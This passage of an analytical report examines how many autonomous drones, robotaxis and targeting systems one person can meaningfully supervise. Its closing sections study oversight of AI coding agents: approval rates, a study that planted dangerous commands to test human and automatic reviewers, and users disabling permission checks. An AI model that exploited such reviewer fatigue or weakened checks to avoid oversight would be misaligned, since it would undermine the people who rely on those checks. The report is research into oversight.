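The proposal could also lighten the supervisor's work by moving some of it to the pilots of crewed aircraft. In certain areas, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Watching for crewed aircraft took up most of the Wing pilots' attention, so this change could make larger fleets easier to run, but private pilots would have to avoid small drones that they may struggle to see. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the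 proposal in January 2026. On 3 December, four days before its legal deadline, the final rule was still under White House review.

### Helping a car and driving it

A driverless car can request help from a person in a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane. In remote assistance, the person looks at what the car's sensors show and answers a question or suggests a way forward, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. A remote assistant can help many cars in turn. In remote driving, the person operates the car over the network and can drive only one at a time.

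Most American companies describe their remote staff as assistants. Waymo told Congress that its staff do not "directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In rare cases, some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done this only in training. Tesla allows its remote staff to take over and drive its cars at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

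Network delay matters more for remote driving. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 feet in that time, and one at 10 mph travels about 4 feet. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its American staff and 250 to its staff overseas. These delays make little difference to a parked car waiting for advice, but the advice could be out of date if traffic is moving around the car.

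### One assistant for 43 cars

Waymo (2026) published the figures behind its ratio of cars to assistants in February. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. At that mileage, if the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant.

The assistants work 11,760 hours a week between them, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. At the invented rate of $40 an hour, their work costs $1.18 per ride. One assistant for every moving car would cost about $27 per ride, which could easily exceed the fare.

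The ratio does not show how often the cars need help. If assistants are busy 70% of the time, the same 70 people could be answering a 30-second question every four miles a car drives, or handling a ten-minute problem every 80 miles. Those would be very different levels of autonomy, and telling them apart requires knowing the number and length of the requests.

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for that number. On 3 February 2026 his office wrote to Waymo that many companies had not disclosed how many remote staff they employed or how many cars each worker was responsible for (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It sent similar letters to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox, with 14 questions on matters such as how often staff intervened, where they worked and what qualifications they had. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's safety chief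 revealed that some of its assistants were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, also raised concerns about remote staff.

On 31 March Markey's office released the findings of its investigation into seven companies, along with a letter to the federal road-safety regulator. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervened. The office published no ratio of staff to vehicles for the six companies other than Waymo, so Waymo's figures cannot serve as an industry average. The investigation also found no federal standards for remote assistance.

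Unless a company discloses how many requests its cars send to remote operators, a regulator cannot tell whether a company that doubles its fleet with the same staff has improved its software or is giving each request less attention. Companies may have commercial reasons for keeping the number secret. A high number also does not necessarily mean that a car is unsafe, because it might be programmed to request confirmation before doing something it could have done alone.

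### Wrong advice about a school bus

In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office cited the case. All seven companies had claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo had written that its software could reject an assistant's suggestion, but it did not do so in this case.

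It is not clear why the assistant was wrong. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a network delay had made the information out of date, but did not answer either question. There is also no evidence that the assistant was overloaded, so the case does not show that 43 cars per person is too many.

Waymo's software acted on bad advice from a person, the reverse of what happened in the simulator experiments. A human check adds little safety if the software treats the answer as certain. Comparing the answer with the car's own camera images might have caught the mistake. But that only works if the software can recognise a stopped school bus, and a car may request help because its software can't interpret the scene reliably.

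### What carries over to armed forces

A company with too few supervisors can reduce the work by pausing new flights, keeping some cars parked, or serving a smaller area, as Flytrex does with its three-mile limit. Air Force squadrons had less freedom, because the Joint Staff overrode some of their refusals to fly more patrols. A company that expands its fleet also has to pay for the extra staff itself, which discourages careless expansion but gives the company a constant reason to employ fewer people.

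Several of the companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. The delay annoys passengers but is usually harmless. However, stopping is not always safe, since a car may need advice to get out of a traffic lane, and a drone needs somewhere to land. Some commercial mistakes are also as irreversible as a strike on the wrong house, since a car that passes a school bus could kill a child.

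Simultaneous problems can overload the operators of both kinds of fleet. At Fort Campbell, a network failure caused the longest period of overload for a swarm commander. If a similar failure or a sudden road closure left one in ten of Waymo's 1,600 moving cars needing help at once, the 70 assistants would face 160 requests, even if they had been almost idle a minute earlier. An average of 43 cars per assistant is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has enough staff for such surges.

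Boredom is a risk for military operators too. Some Wing pilots with little else to do missed a change in the weather, and some of Hart's participants lost focus during four quiet hours. An operator watching a largely automated patrol could miss a change in orders in the same way.

Commercial ratios do not show how many armed drones one person could supervise. Wing's pilots had to notice approaching aircraft and bad weather, and they responded to either by pausing. Nobody was hiding from them or imitating a harmless object, and they never had to work out who was inside a building. Waymo's ratio might be some guide to supervising military supply trucks on a guarded road, but it would be a poor guide to supervising strikes.

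The companies have taken people out of moment-by-moment control with little sign of a lasting shortage of operators. This also weakens the claim that autonomy comes from a lack of people, since the wish to pay fewer of them can be enough. The Air Force likewise remained interested in automation after it had filled its pilot posts. A shortage could still speed up the change, but an increase in machines per person does not prove that a shortage caused it.

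Armed forces could most usefully copy the way a driverless car typically stops when no operator responds. The simulated drones under management by exception fired instead. If an armed drone held its fire until someone approved, a shortage of operators would lead to missed targets rather than unchecked strikes. But an enemy who knew this would have a strong reason to jam the radio link, a problem that delivery companies seldom face.

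## Ukraine: too few operators, too much jamming

Both armies in Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones, and the Ukrainian army is badly short of people. Either problem is a reason to let drones do more by themselves. The war is therefore the largest test so far of whether a shortage of operators pushes humans out of the loop, but it is often hard to tell whether jamming or the shortage led to a particular change.

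Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Many carry explosives and crash into their targets. One pilot normally flies one drone at a time. Ukraine's drone units hit nearly 180,000 targets in May 2026, 12.7% more than in April, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026).

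### A shortage of soldiers and a shortage of pilots

Front-line units often have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some have 30% (Livingstone, 2026, *‘We don’t have infantry’*). In some places no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and analysts put the army's total shortfall at 300,000. Russia has roughly three times as many people to draw on, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

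Those figures cover the whole army, not drone crews specifically. The shortage of infantry is one reason that Ukraine uses so many drones. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) found that Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible answer to the army's lack of people. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that people steered every machine by remote control. The attack took soldiers off the battlefield, but it required dozens of operators and left no decisions to software.

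Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and ArmyInform puts production for 2026 at seven million. If the army uses drones as fast as factories make them, and each pilot flies as often as in 2024, it needs 3.5 times as many pilots. The Australian Army Research Centre reports a much steeper rise in use, from about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 to over 200,000 in 2025. Its 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with that year's production of around 167,000 a month.

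Ukraine does not seem to lack people who want to fly drones. About a third of the volunteers who completed recruitment in January and February 2026 chose drone jobs, according to RazomUA's *A Third of Recruits Opt for Drones*, which cites the defence ministry. Training them takes months. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) describes 51 days of basic training, then five weeks at an army drone centre. The Azov Corps, which is well known for its drone units, adds three or four weeks, bringing the total to about 15 or 16 weeks. A Reaper crew needs roughly a year of training, so Ukraine should be able to fill its posts faster than the US Air Force did, although Ukraine must also replace pilots lost to enemy fire, which the Air Force did not have to do.

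Both armies hunt drone crews. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, says an unnamed Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. That is an extreme case. Ukraine hit 26% more Russian pilot positions in March 2026 than in February, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia building a 165,000-strong drone army. We cannot afford to stop*.

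Fedorov wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. Remote work would save lives, but it wouldn't reduce the number of operators needed, and it would make them depend even more on a working link.

Some developers say autonomy could make the number of pilots irrelevant. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, told Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". He sells the technology, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* similarly argues that launching 700 autonomous interceptors, the drones that destroy other drones, is much easier than coordinating 700 pilots. If autonomy worked this well, Ukraine's strength in the air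 would depend on how many drones it could build rather than how many pilots it could train.

### Jamming, and the cable that defeats it

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the pilot loses the video, the controls or both. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, and larger ones that cover much more ground. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings block the signal too, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50% of the time.

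Jamming makes the shortage of pilots worse. If 15% of flights succeed, a pilot needs an average of about seven flights for each hit. If 75% succeed, the average falls to 1.3. An army that solved its jamming problem would therefore need fewer pilots for the same number of hits, even if it had never tried to save staff.

Fibre-optic drones get around jamming but don't ease the shortage of operators. They unwind a thin cable as they fly, which carries the video and commands, so no jammer can interrupt them. Each drone still needs its own pilot. An army should therefore want many of these drones if its main worry is jamming, but prefer guidance software if its main worry is having too few pilots.

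Russia began to use drones controlled through fibre-optic cables widely in 2024, and by spring 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting.

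This suggests that jamming was the more urgent problem, but the armies might have chosen guidance software over cable if the software had worked. In early 2024 Ukrainian units bought many cheap guidance kits that came without training. The kits worked badly, and by June the units had lost interest, according to the head of another guidance company.

### What software has taken over

Ukrainian companies mostly automate one job at a time and sell the result as a small module that fits many kinds of drone.

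| Job | Does it save operators? | Does it defeat jamming? | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Yes, on the way to and from the target | Yes, if the drone can manage without GPS | Where to go and what to attack |
| Target recognition | It saves some searching | Only in combination with guidance | Whether the object is a proper target |
| Terminal guidance | Indirectly, because fewer flights fail | Yes, close to the target | Which target to lock on to |
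| Coordination of several drones | Yes | Partly | Each strike, or only the area, depending on the system |

Automated navigation saves pilots the most time on reconnaissance flights. With a module from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, a small drone flies to an observation point, watches for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera, so one operator can run several drones. Sine's chief executive told the outlet cited by Mukhina that 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance, where no one has to decide whether to fire.

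Long-range attack drones need automatic navigation because they must cross a 60 km strip of jamming along the Russian border. An onboard computer locates the drone by comparing its camera view with stored satellite images. A route can have over 1,000 waypoints. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. The operator still steers most of the final approach. Much of the work has therefore moved from pilots to planners and intelligence officers, which fits the autonomy paradox. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let these drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities.

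Target recognition software finds an object in the video, classifies it, for example as a tank or a person, and then tracks it. According to CSIS, it works at an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. But one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets even at 500 metres, the Institute for the Study of War reports. The difference may come from the cameras, since many Ukrainian drones carry cheap analogue ones.

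Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a person but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said it can also mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. Removing the human now might reduce the need for pilots, but it would mean attacking people based on little more than their shape.

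The analysis of intercepted messages is a clearer case of automation to save staff, because jamming has nothing to do with it. The company Griselda uses software to transcribe Russian conversations and pick out names and places, and its founder estimates that this cuts the human work by 99%. The results appear on a shared map, where drone operators can check them.

### The last 500 metres

Terminal guidance is the form of autonomy that has come closest to ordinary use at the front. CSIS describes how a pilot uses one popular system, the VGI-9:

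1. The pilot enters a PIN, so that the enemy cannot use the targeting function of a captured drone.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area. If jamming interrupts the link, a "cruise control" mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through.
3. The pilot finds a target on the video, confirms it by eye and locks on.
4. The drone flies itself into the target. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

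The Fourth Law's system takes over for about the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). That is more than the 200 to 300 metres a portable jammer covers. The head of the company's test team told NPR that humans select the targets and that the drones are useful because they are hard to jam.

CSIS reports that guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that a unit may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since a hit takes 5 to 10 drones on average at the old rates and fewer than 1.5 at the new ones. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which is right if the old rate was 20%, but the midpoints of the two ranges, 15% and 75%, give a factor of five.

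These numbers come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent about a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, based on one brigade's preliminary results. One of his colleagues has claimed only that guidance makes a drone two to four times more effective. The gain also depends on the pilot. Skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50% of the time, so reaching 75% would multiply their success rate by 1.5 to 2.5.

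Guidance was a response to jamming, but it also reduces the need for pilots because each target takes fewer flights. It shortens some training too. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day.

Guidance saves money too. A basic attack drone can cost $400, according to The Cipher Brief, and CSIS prices a guidance module at $50 to $100. At a 15% success rate, each hit uses up about $2,700 worth of drones. Adding a $100 module would cut that to about $670 if it raised the success rate to 75%. An army with plenty of pilots and no jamming problem would still want the module if it improved accuracy that much.

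Soldiers at the front were less impressed in 2025. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that could not follow a vehicle over rough ground, according to Euromaidan Press. The technology seems to have improved since. In October 2026 NPR watched a drone lock on to a car driving along a dirt road and follow it without help. This was a company demonstration, but dozens of Ukrainian units were already using the drone.

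With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, but jamming can leave them out of the loop for the last few seconds of the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If a civilian walks up to the target vehicle in that time and the link is down, the pilot cannot call off the attack. Artillery crews likewise cannot call back a shell they have fired.

### One pilot and a group of drones

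Lasar's Group is the best example of using automation to save operators. The unit uses route-planning software to give each pilot up to five bombers, and the pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to line up its strike. The targets are 35 to 60 km away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, so a pilot with one bomber would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

If lining up a strike takes four minutes, five strikes take 20 minutes of a roughly 54-minute round trip, or 37% of the pilot's time. That is well below the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. But if all five bombers arrive together, the last has to wait 16 minutes near the target. They therefore have to attack one after another, as Mukhina describes, which probably makes them easier to shoot down than if they all attacked at once.

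Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer leaves more decisions to the drones. A person marks the area to attack, and the drones settle the timing and method among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*. They choose the order of attack and can change it if one has a low battery, according to Cherevko (2025), *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. Euromaidan Press reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had flown over a hundred of these missions. One recent operation had used just three drones. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that the software both reduces operators' workload and resists jamming, so its use does not show whether the motive was the operator shortage or the jamming.

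Marking an area instead of a target changes what the person decides. The two are nearly the same when the area contains only a trench full of soldiers, but not when it contains a village. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian weapons, warns that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong but cannot do so with a swarm.

RUSI's 2026 commentary *One Operator, Many Platforms*, by Richard Drake, argues for one-to-many control. Drake thinks human attention now limits how many cheap drones an army can use. Each additional drone brings another video feed and more decisions, and NATO countries cannot assume they will have enough people or training capacity to give every drone its own operator. Drones also need new software or sensors every 6 to 12 weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, and each update requires more training.

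Drake proposes supervisory control, in which an operator gives drones orders such as "orbit and search this area" and still authorises attacks. Small teams could work from protected positions and send fewer radio signals for the enemy to detect. Drake doesn't say how many drones each operator would supervise or estimate how many attacks one person can properly authorise. In simulators, experienced operators struggled to follow three video feeds, and Euromaidan Press reports that pilots in Ukraine find it difficult to handle more than five drones at once.

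RUSI, a London defence institute, lists Drake as a guest contributor and does not name an employer, so it is unclear whether Drake has a commercial interest in the systems the commentary recommends. Such an interest would not change the argument, but a buyer would want to know about it before accepting the claim that armies should change how they buy drones.

### Most missions still need a skilled pilot

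In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it made that year. In September 2025 Azhnyuk predicted that most front-line drones would have onboard guidance within six to nine months (Ukraine's Arms Monitor). A year later, people still flew most drone missions, and this was changing only gradually, according to *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). The prediction could still have been partly right, because a drone with terminal guidance needs a pilot for most of the flight.

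Experienced pilots regularly fly FPV drones 15 to 25 km, while a beginner may struggle to fly the same model a few kilometres. Terminal guidance does not make up for this difference in skill, because it covers only the last 500 metres, or 2 to 3% of such a flight. The pilot must still fly through wind and jamming and find a target worth attacking. Kryzhanivska attributes part of the success of the Hornet, an American drone with AI features, to the experienced Azov pilots who flew it.

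Many of Matlack and Gill's interviewees in Ukraine credited the pilot with up to 80% of a mission's success. Some of them ran training schools, so they had reason to stress skill. Their estimate also seems to conflict with the large improvements that guidance companies claim. Both could be partly right if guidance helps most when the pilot can reliably reach the target area.

Automation can also require extra people. Yevhen Lesin, from a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and needs more people. Ground robots also remain hard to automate on cratered roads. The company DevDroid's robots drive themselves only over short stretches without a signal, and then the operator takes over again. This autonomy compensates for the lost link and does not save an operator.

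### Russian practice

If a lack of people were the main reason to remove human approval, we would expect Ukraine to have gone further than Russia in removing it. Russia has more people and is training them in large numbers. Its drone force had 101,000 members in early April 2026 and was due to reach 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures reported by Euromaidan Press. Matlack and Gill cite a Russian plan to train 1.5 million operators by 2030. These plans suggest that Russia wants many more operators than it has but expects to find them.

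Yet the clearest report of a drone that attacks without approval is about a Russian one. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a group of six drones with wings of different colours, apparently so they could recognise one another. Each reportedly navigates visually using the terrain, selects its own target and attacks without an operator's authorisation. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. The drone is probably the V2U, the munition built to work where radio control is impossible.

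The drone has a range of up to 80 km, and one version can fly more than 100 km. A steady video link is difficult to maintain at that distance no matter how many pilots are available, so jamming and range explain the design better than a shortage of pilots does. The evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and it describes what the drone can do. It is not known how often the drone has chosen a target entirely by itself.

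Russia has not adopted this approach for all its drones. Operators select the targets for the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that entered serial production in 2025. Russia's Lancet drone had trouble with automatic guidance. In a video published in January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### Control in name only

The Cipher Brief argues that human control in Ukraine may continue in name only once the conditions that make it meaningful are gone. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy objects a week in video. People must validate the targets before anyone attacks them. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve whatever the system proposes, and says this has already happened in other wars, including in Gaza.

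The volume alone does not show that careless approval has happened in Ukraine. Twelve thousand objects a week is about 71 an hour. If one person at a time checked them all, each check could last about 50 seconds, but with ten people working at once, each could last over eight minutes. The article gives good reasons to look for careless approval but no direct evidence of it, since it does not report how many people do the checking, how long they take or how often they refuse.

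Terminal guidance and swarms can weaken human control even when nobody approves a target carelessly. With terminal guidance, a pilot may examine a target carefully and then be unable to stop the attack. The supervisor of a swarm may never see the individual target. Hiring more people would help check proposed targets, but it would not restore a jammed link.

### Has staffing alone moved the decision to strike?

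| System | A person's part in the strike | Likely reasons for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group bombers | Lines up each strike | Too few pilots |
| FPV drones with terminal guidance | Selects the target but may be unable to stop the attack | Jamming, cost and too few skilled pilots |
| Swarmer's groups of drones | Marks the area | Heavy workload and jamming |
| Ukraine's Octopus interceptor | Sets the rules beforehand | Speed, numbers and probably staffing |
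| Russia's group-attack drone | Reportedly gives no approval | Probably jamming and range |

None of these cases shows staffing alone moving the decision to strike from a person to a machine. The stated purpose of the bombers was saving pilots, but a pilot still directs every attack. The Russian drone operates with the least human approval, even though Russia has more people than Ukraine.

Octopus, which is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, comes closest. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. But pilots already steer most Ukrainian interceptors by hand, according to Kyiv Independent, so human reactions are not always too slow. In May 2026, Ukraine shot down about 130 Shaheds a day, or about 4,000 in total. Shaheds are Russia's long-range attack drones, which can appear almost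 anywhere in a large country, so keeping enough pilots ready would take a great many people. A staff shortage therefore probably contributed to the decision not to require approval.

Octopus attacks machines with nobody on board, which makes it much easier to accept than a drone that selects people. It could still hit a crewed aircraft by mistake, as the Patriot system did in Iraq. A commander who comes to rely on automatic interception might also want to automate attacks on other targets. But Ukraine's stated approach still leaves engagement decisions to people, and CSIS found that the country's long-term plans do too.

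Some Ukrainian leaders expect humans to play a smaller part in decisions to attack. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, has predicted that by 2027 they will have a reduced role or none. If that happens, fibre-optic drones would help to show why, because their pilots keep a clear picture and full control until impact despite jamming. If an army let software choose targets for those drones too, jamming could not be the reason, and a shortage of pilots would be a much stronger explanation.

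## Human approval when machines propose more than people can check

Drone pilots in Ukraine mostly find their own targets. When software finds the targets, people approve or refuse what it proposes. If proposals arrive faster than anyone can check them, a person can stay in the loop for every strike and still decide very little. People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code, have the same problem. The companies that make the agents have published much better data about it than any army has.

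### Lavender and the 20-second check

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects it could kill. The article relied on unnamed intelligence officers. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen a name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

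According to Abraham, the army had first checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. Checking a random sample of that size gives a good estimate of the error rate but corrects only the mistakes in the sample. If one name in ten on a list of 30,000 is wrong, 3,000 people are on it by mistake, and checking that each target is male would remove only the women.

The Israeli military disputes this account. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirms that intelligence officers use AI but says the output is advisory and humans make the key decisions. It also told +972 that an analyst must independently verify each target. Both accounts could be true if the rules required a check and some officers did it in 20 seconds.

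Abraham's article is good evidence that some officers approved targets with very little checking. It cannot establish an average for the army, because the 20-second figure comes from one person describing a personal routine. The wide coverage that followed adds little evidence, since most of it relies on the same interviews. Longreads (2024) reprinted the 20-second passage, and Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian. Logs of how long each review took and how often officers refused approval would be much stronger evidence.

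Abraham's article also quotes an unusually direct statement of the staffing motive. In a 2021 book about combining human and artificial intelligence, published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The American planning documents of 2009 and 2014 gave staffing as a reason to automate flight and video analysis, but this officer applied the argument to approving targets. The book records one senior officer's views before the war but doesn't explain why the army later set the rules it did.

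A shortage of officers does not convincingly explain reviews as short as 20 seconds. Checking 30,000 names at that speed takes about 167 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes 5,000 hours, which 100 officers could do in one 50-hour week. Ten minutes may be too little to judge whether someone is a militant, and trained analysts are hard to find in wartime. Even so, a large army could probably have spent far more than 20 seconds on each name, so the short reviews seem to reflect its priorities at least as much as its staffing.

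### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply AI to drone video and other intelligence. The programme's director was General Shanahan, who had said there was nothing unmanned about the Air Force's drones. Katrina Manson, who has written a book about the programme, told Tech Policy Press that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, now use the system.

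*Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The study's best-known finding is that about 20 people using Maven could match a team of some 2,000. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the larger team was the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the study described it as widely seen as the most efficient in American military history.

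If that comparison is fair, it is the best counterexample to the autonomy paradox, the argument that automation does not reduce the number of people needed. A hundredfold cut is far larger than anything the Air Force hoped to achieve with its pilots. But the comparison is apparently between a team in exercises and one in a real war, and the 20 people do not include the engineers who build and maintain the software. It also covers only how much work the teams did, and we can infer little from that about how often each chose a wrong target.

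A 99% cut in staff doesn't mean a 99% cut in human judgement, because software can take over much of the staff's work without deciding whom to attack. The study found that without Maven, staff collected and processed data, asked for permission and matched weapons to targets by hand, with a risk of error. However, people who handle a target for clerical reasons sometimes notice that something is wrong with it. A team of 20 has fewer chances to do so, and nobody seems to have measured how much that matters.

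According to Army Times, the study gives the Army's ultimate goal as helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". A commander who made each decision personally would have 3.6 seconds for each one. Twenty people sharing the decisions equally would have 72 seconds for each. Many tactical decisions are not strikes, and rejecting a poor target can be quick, so the goal does not mean a thousand attacks an hour. But it suggests that the Army measures progress in decisions per hour, which increase when people check less.

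### The Iran war

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before the system. The average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each, because several teams can work at once and planners can examine a fixed target weeks before a war. If the number of people checking targets did not grow, each target may have received less attention than before. Finding out would require knowing how many reviewers there were and when they approved each target.

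Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he praised AI for cutting processes from hours or days to seconds. The post is good evidence of the official policy on who decides, but an officer who approved everything the software proposed would still be complying with that policy.

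Critics have focused on a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a hearing in Washington that September. Such warnings are reasonable, but they do not show that software proposed the school as a target or that a reviewer had too little time, and people made similar mistakes with paper maps.

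A longer record exists for Somalia, where the American military tried out Maven in its early years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Shabibi's companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is no evidence of more accurate targeting. These findings undermine the claim that the software had already made strikes safer. They are weaker evidence that it made strikes more dangerous, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and that alone could have raised the number of deaths.

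### Approving an AI agent's requests

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default it used to ask the user's permission before taking certain actions, such as running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That percentage does not prove that anyone is careless, because an approval rate means little without knowing how many of the requests were bad. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer OpenAI built for its programming agent, Codex, also approves around 99% of what reaches it.

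Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands by planting some in a coding study. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check.

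| | Human testers | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Caught by this reviewer and missed by the other | 6 | 800 |
| Caught early in a session | About 17% | No change with session length |
| Caught after 50 or more requests | About 5% | No change with session length |

Human testers and the automatic check together would have caught 943 of the commands, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the automatic check alone, so human approval added little protection as a second layer in this test.

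The testers worked in an artificial setting where mistakes could not damage their own projects, and developers with something to lose may read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing a feature of a product it sells. The share of dangerous commands caught is an incomplete measure, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline during a session, since all the testers being compared worked in that setting. The decline also fits the model in which a reviewer's attention became less useful after hours of work.

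Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with automatic checks. Users choose how to supervise the agent, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

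Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests for permission. Part of the difference is probably taste, because a developer can dislike a perfectly safe plan. But users also pay more attention to plans, which are rarer and more meaningful than requests to run the next command. Asking people fewer, larger questions may therefore lead them to make more real decisions.

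### Towards lighter supervision

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving each action long before the company changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

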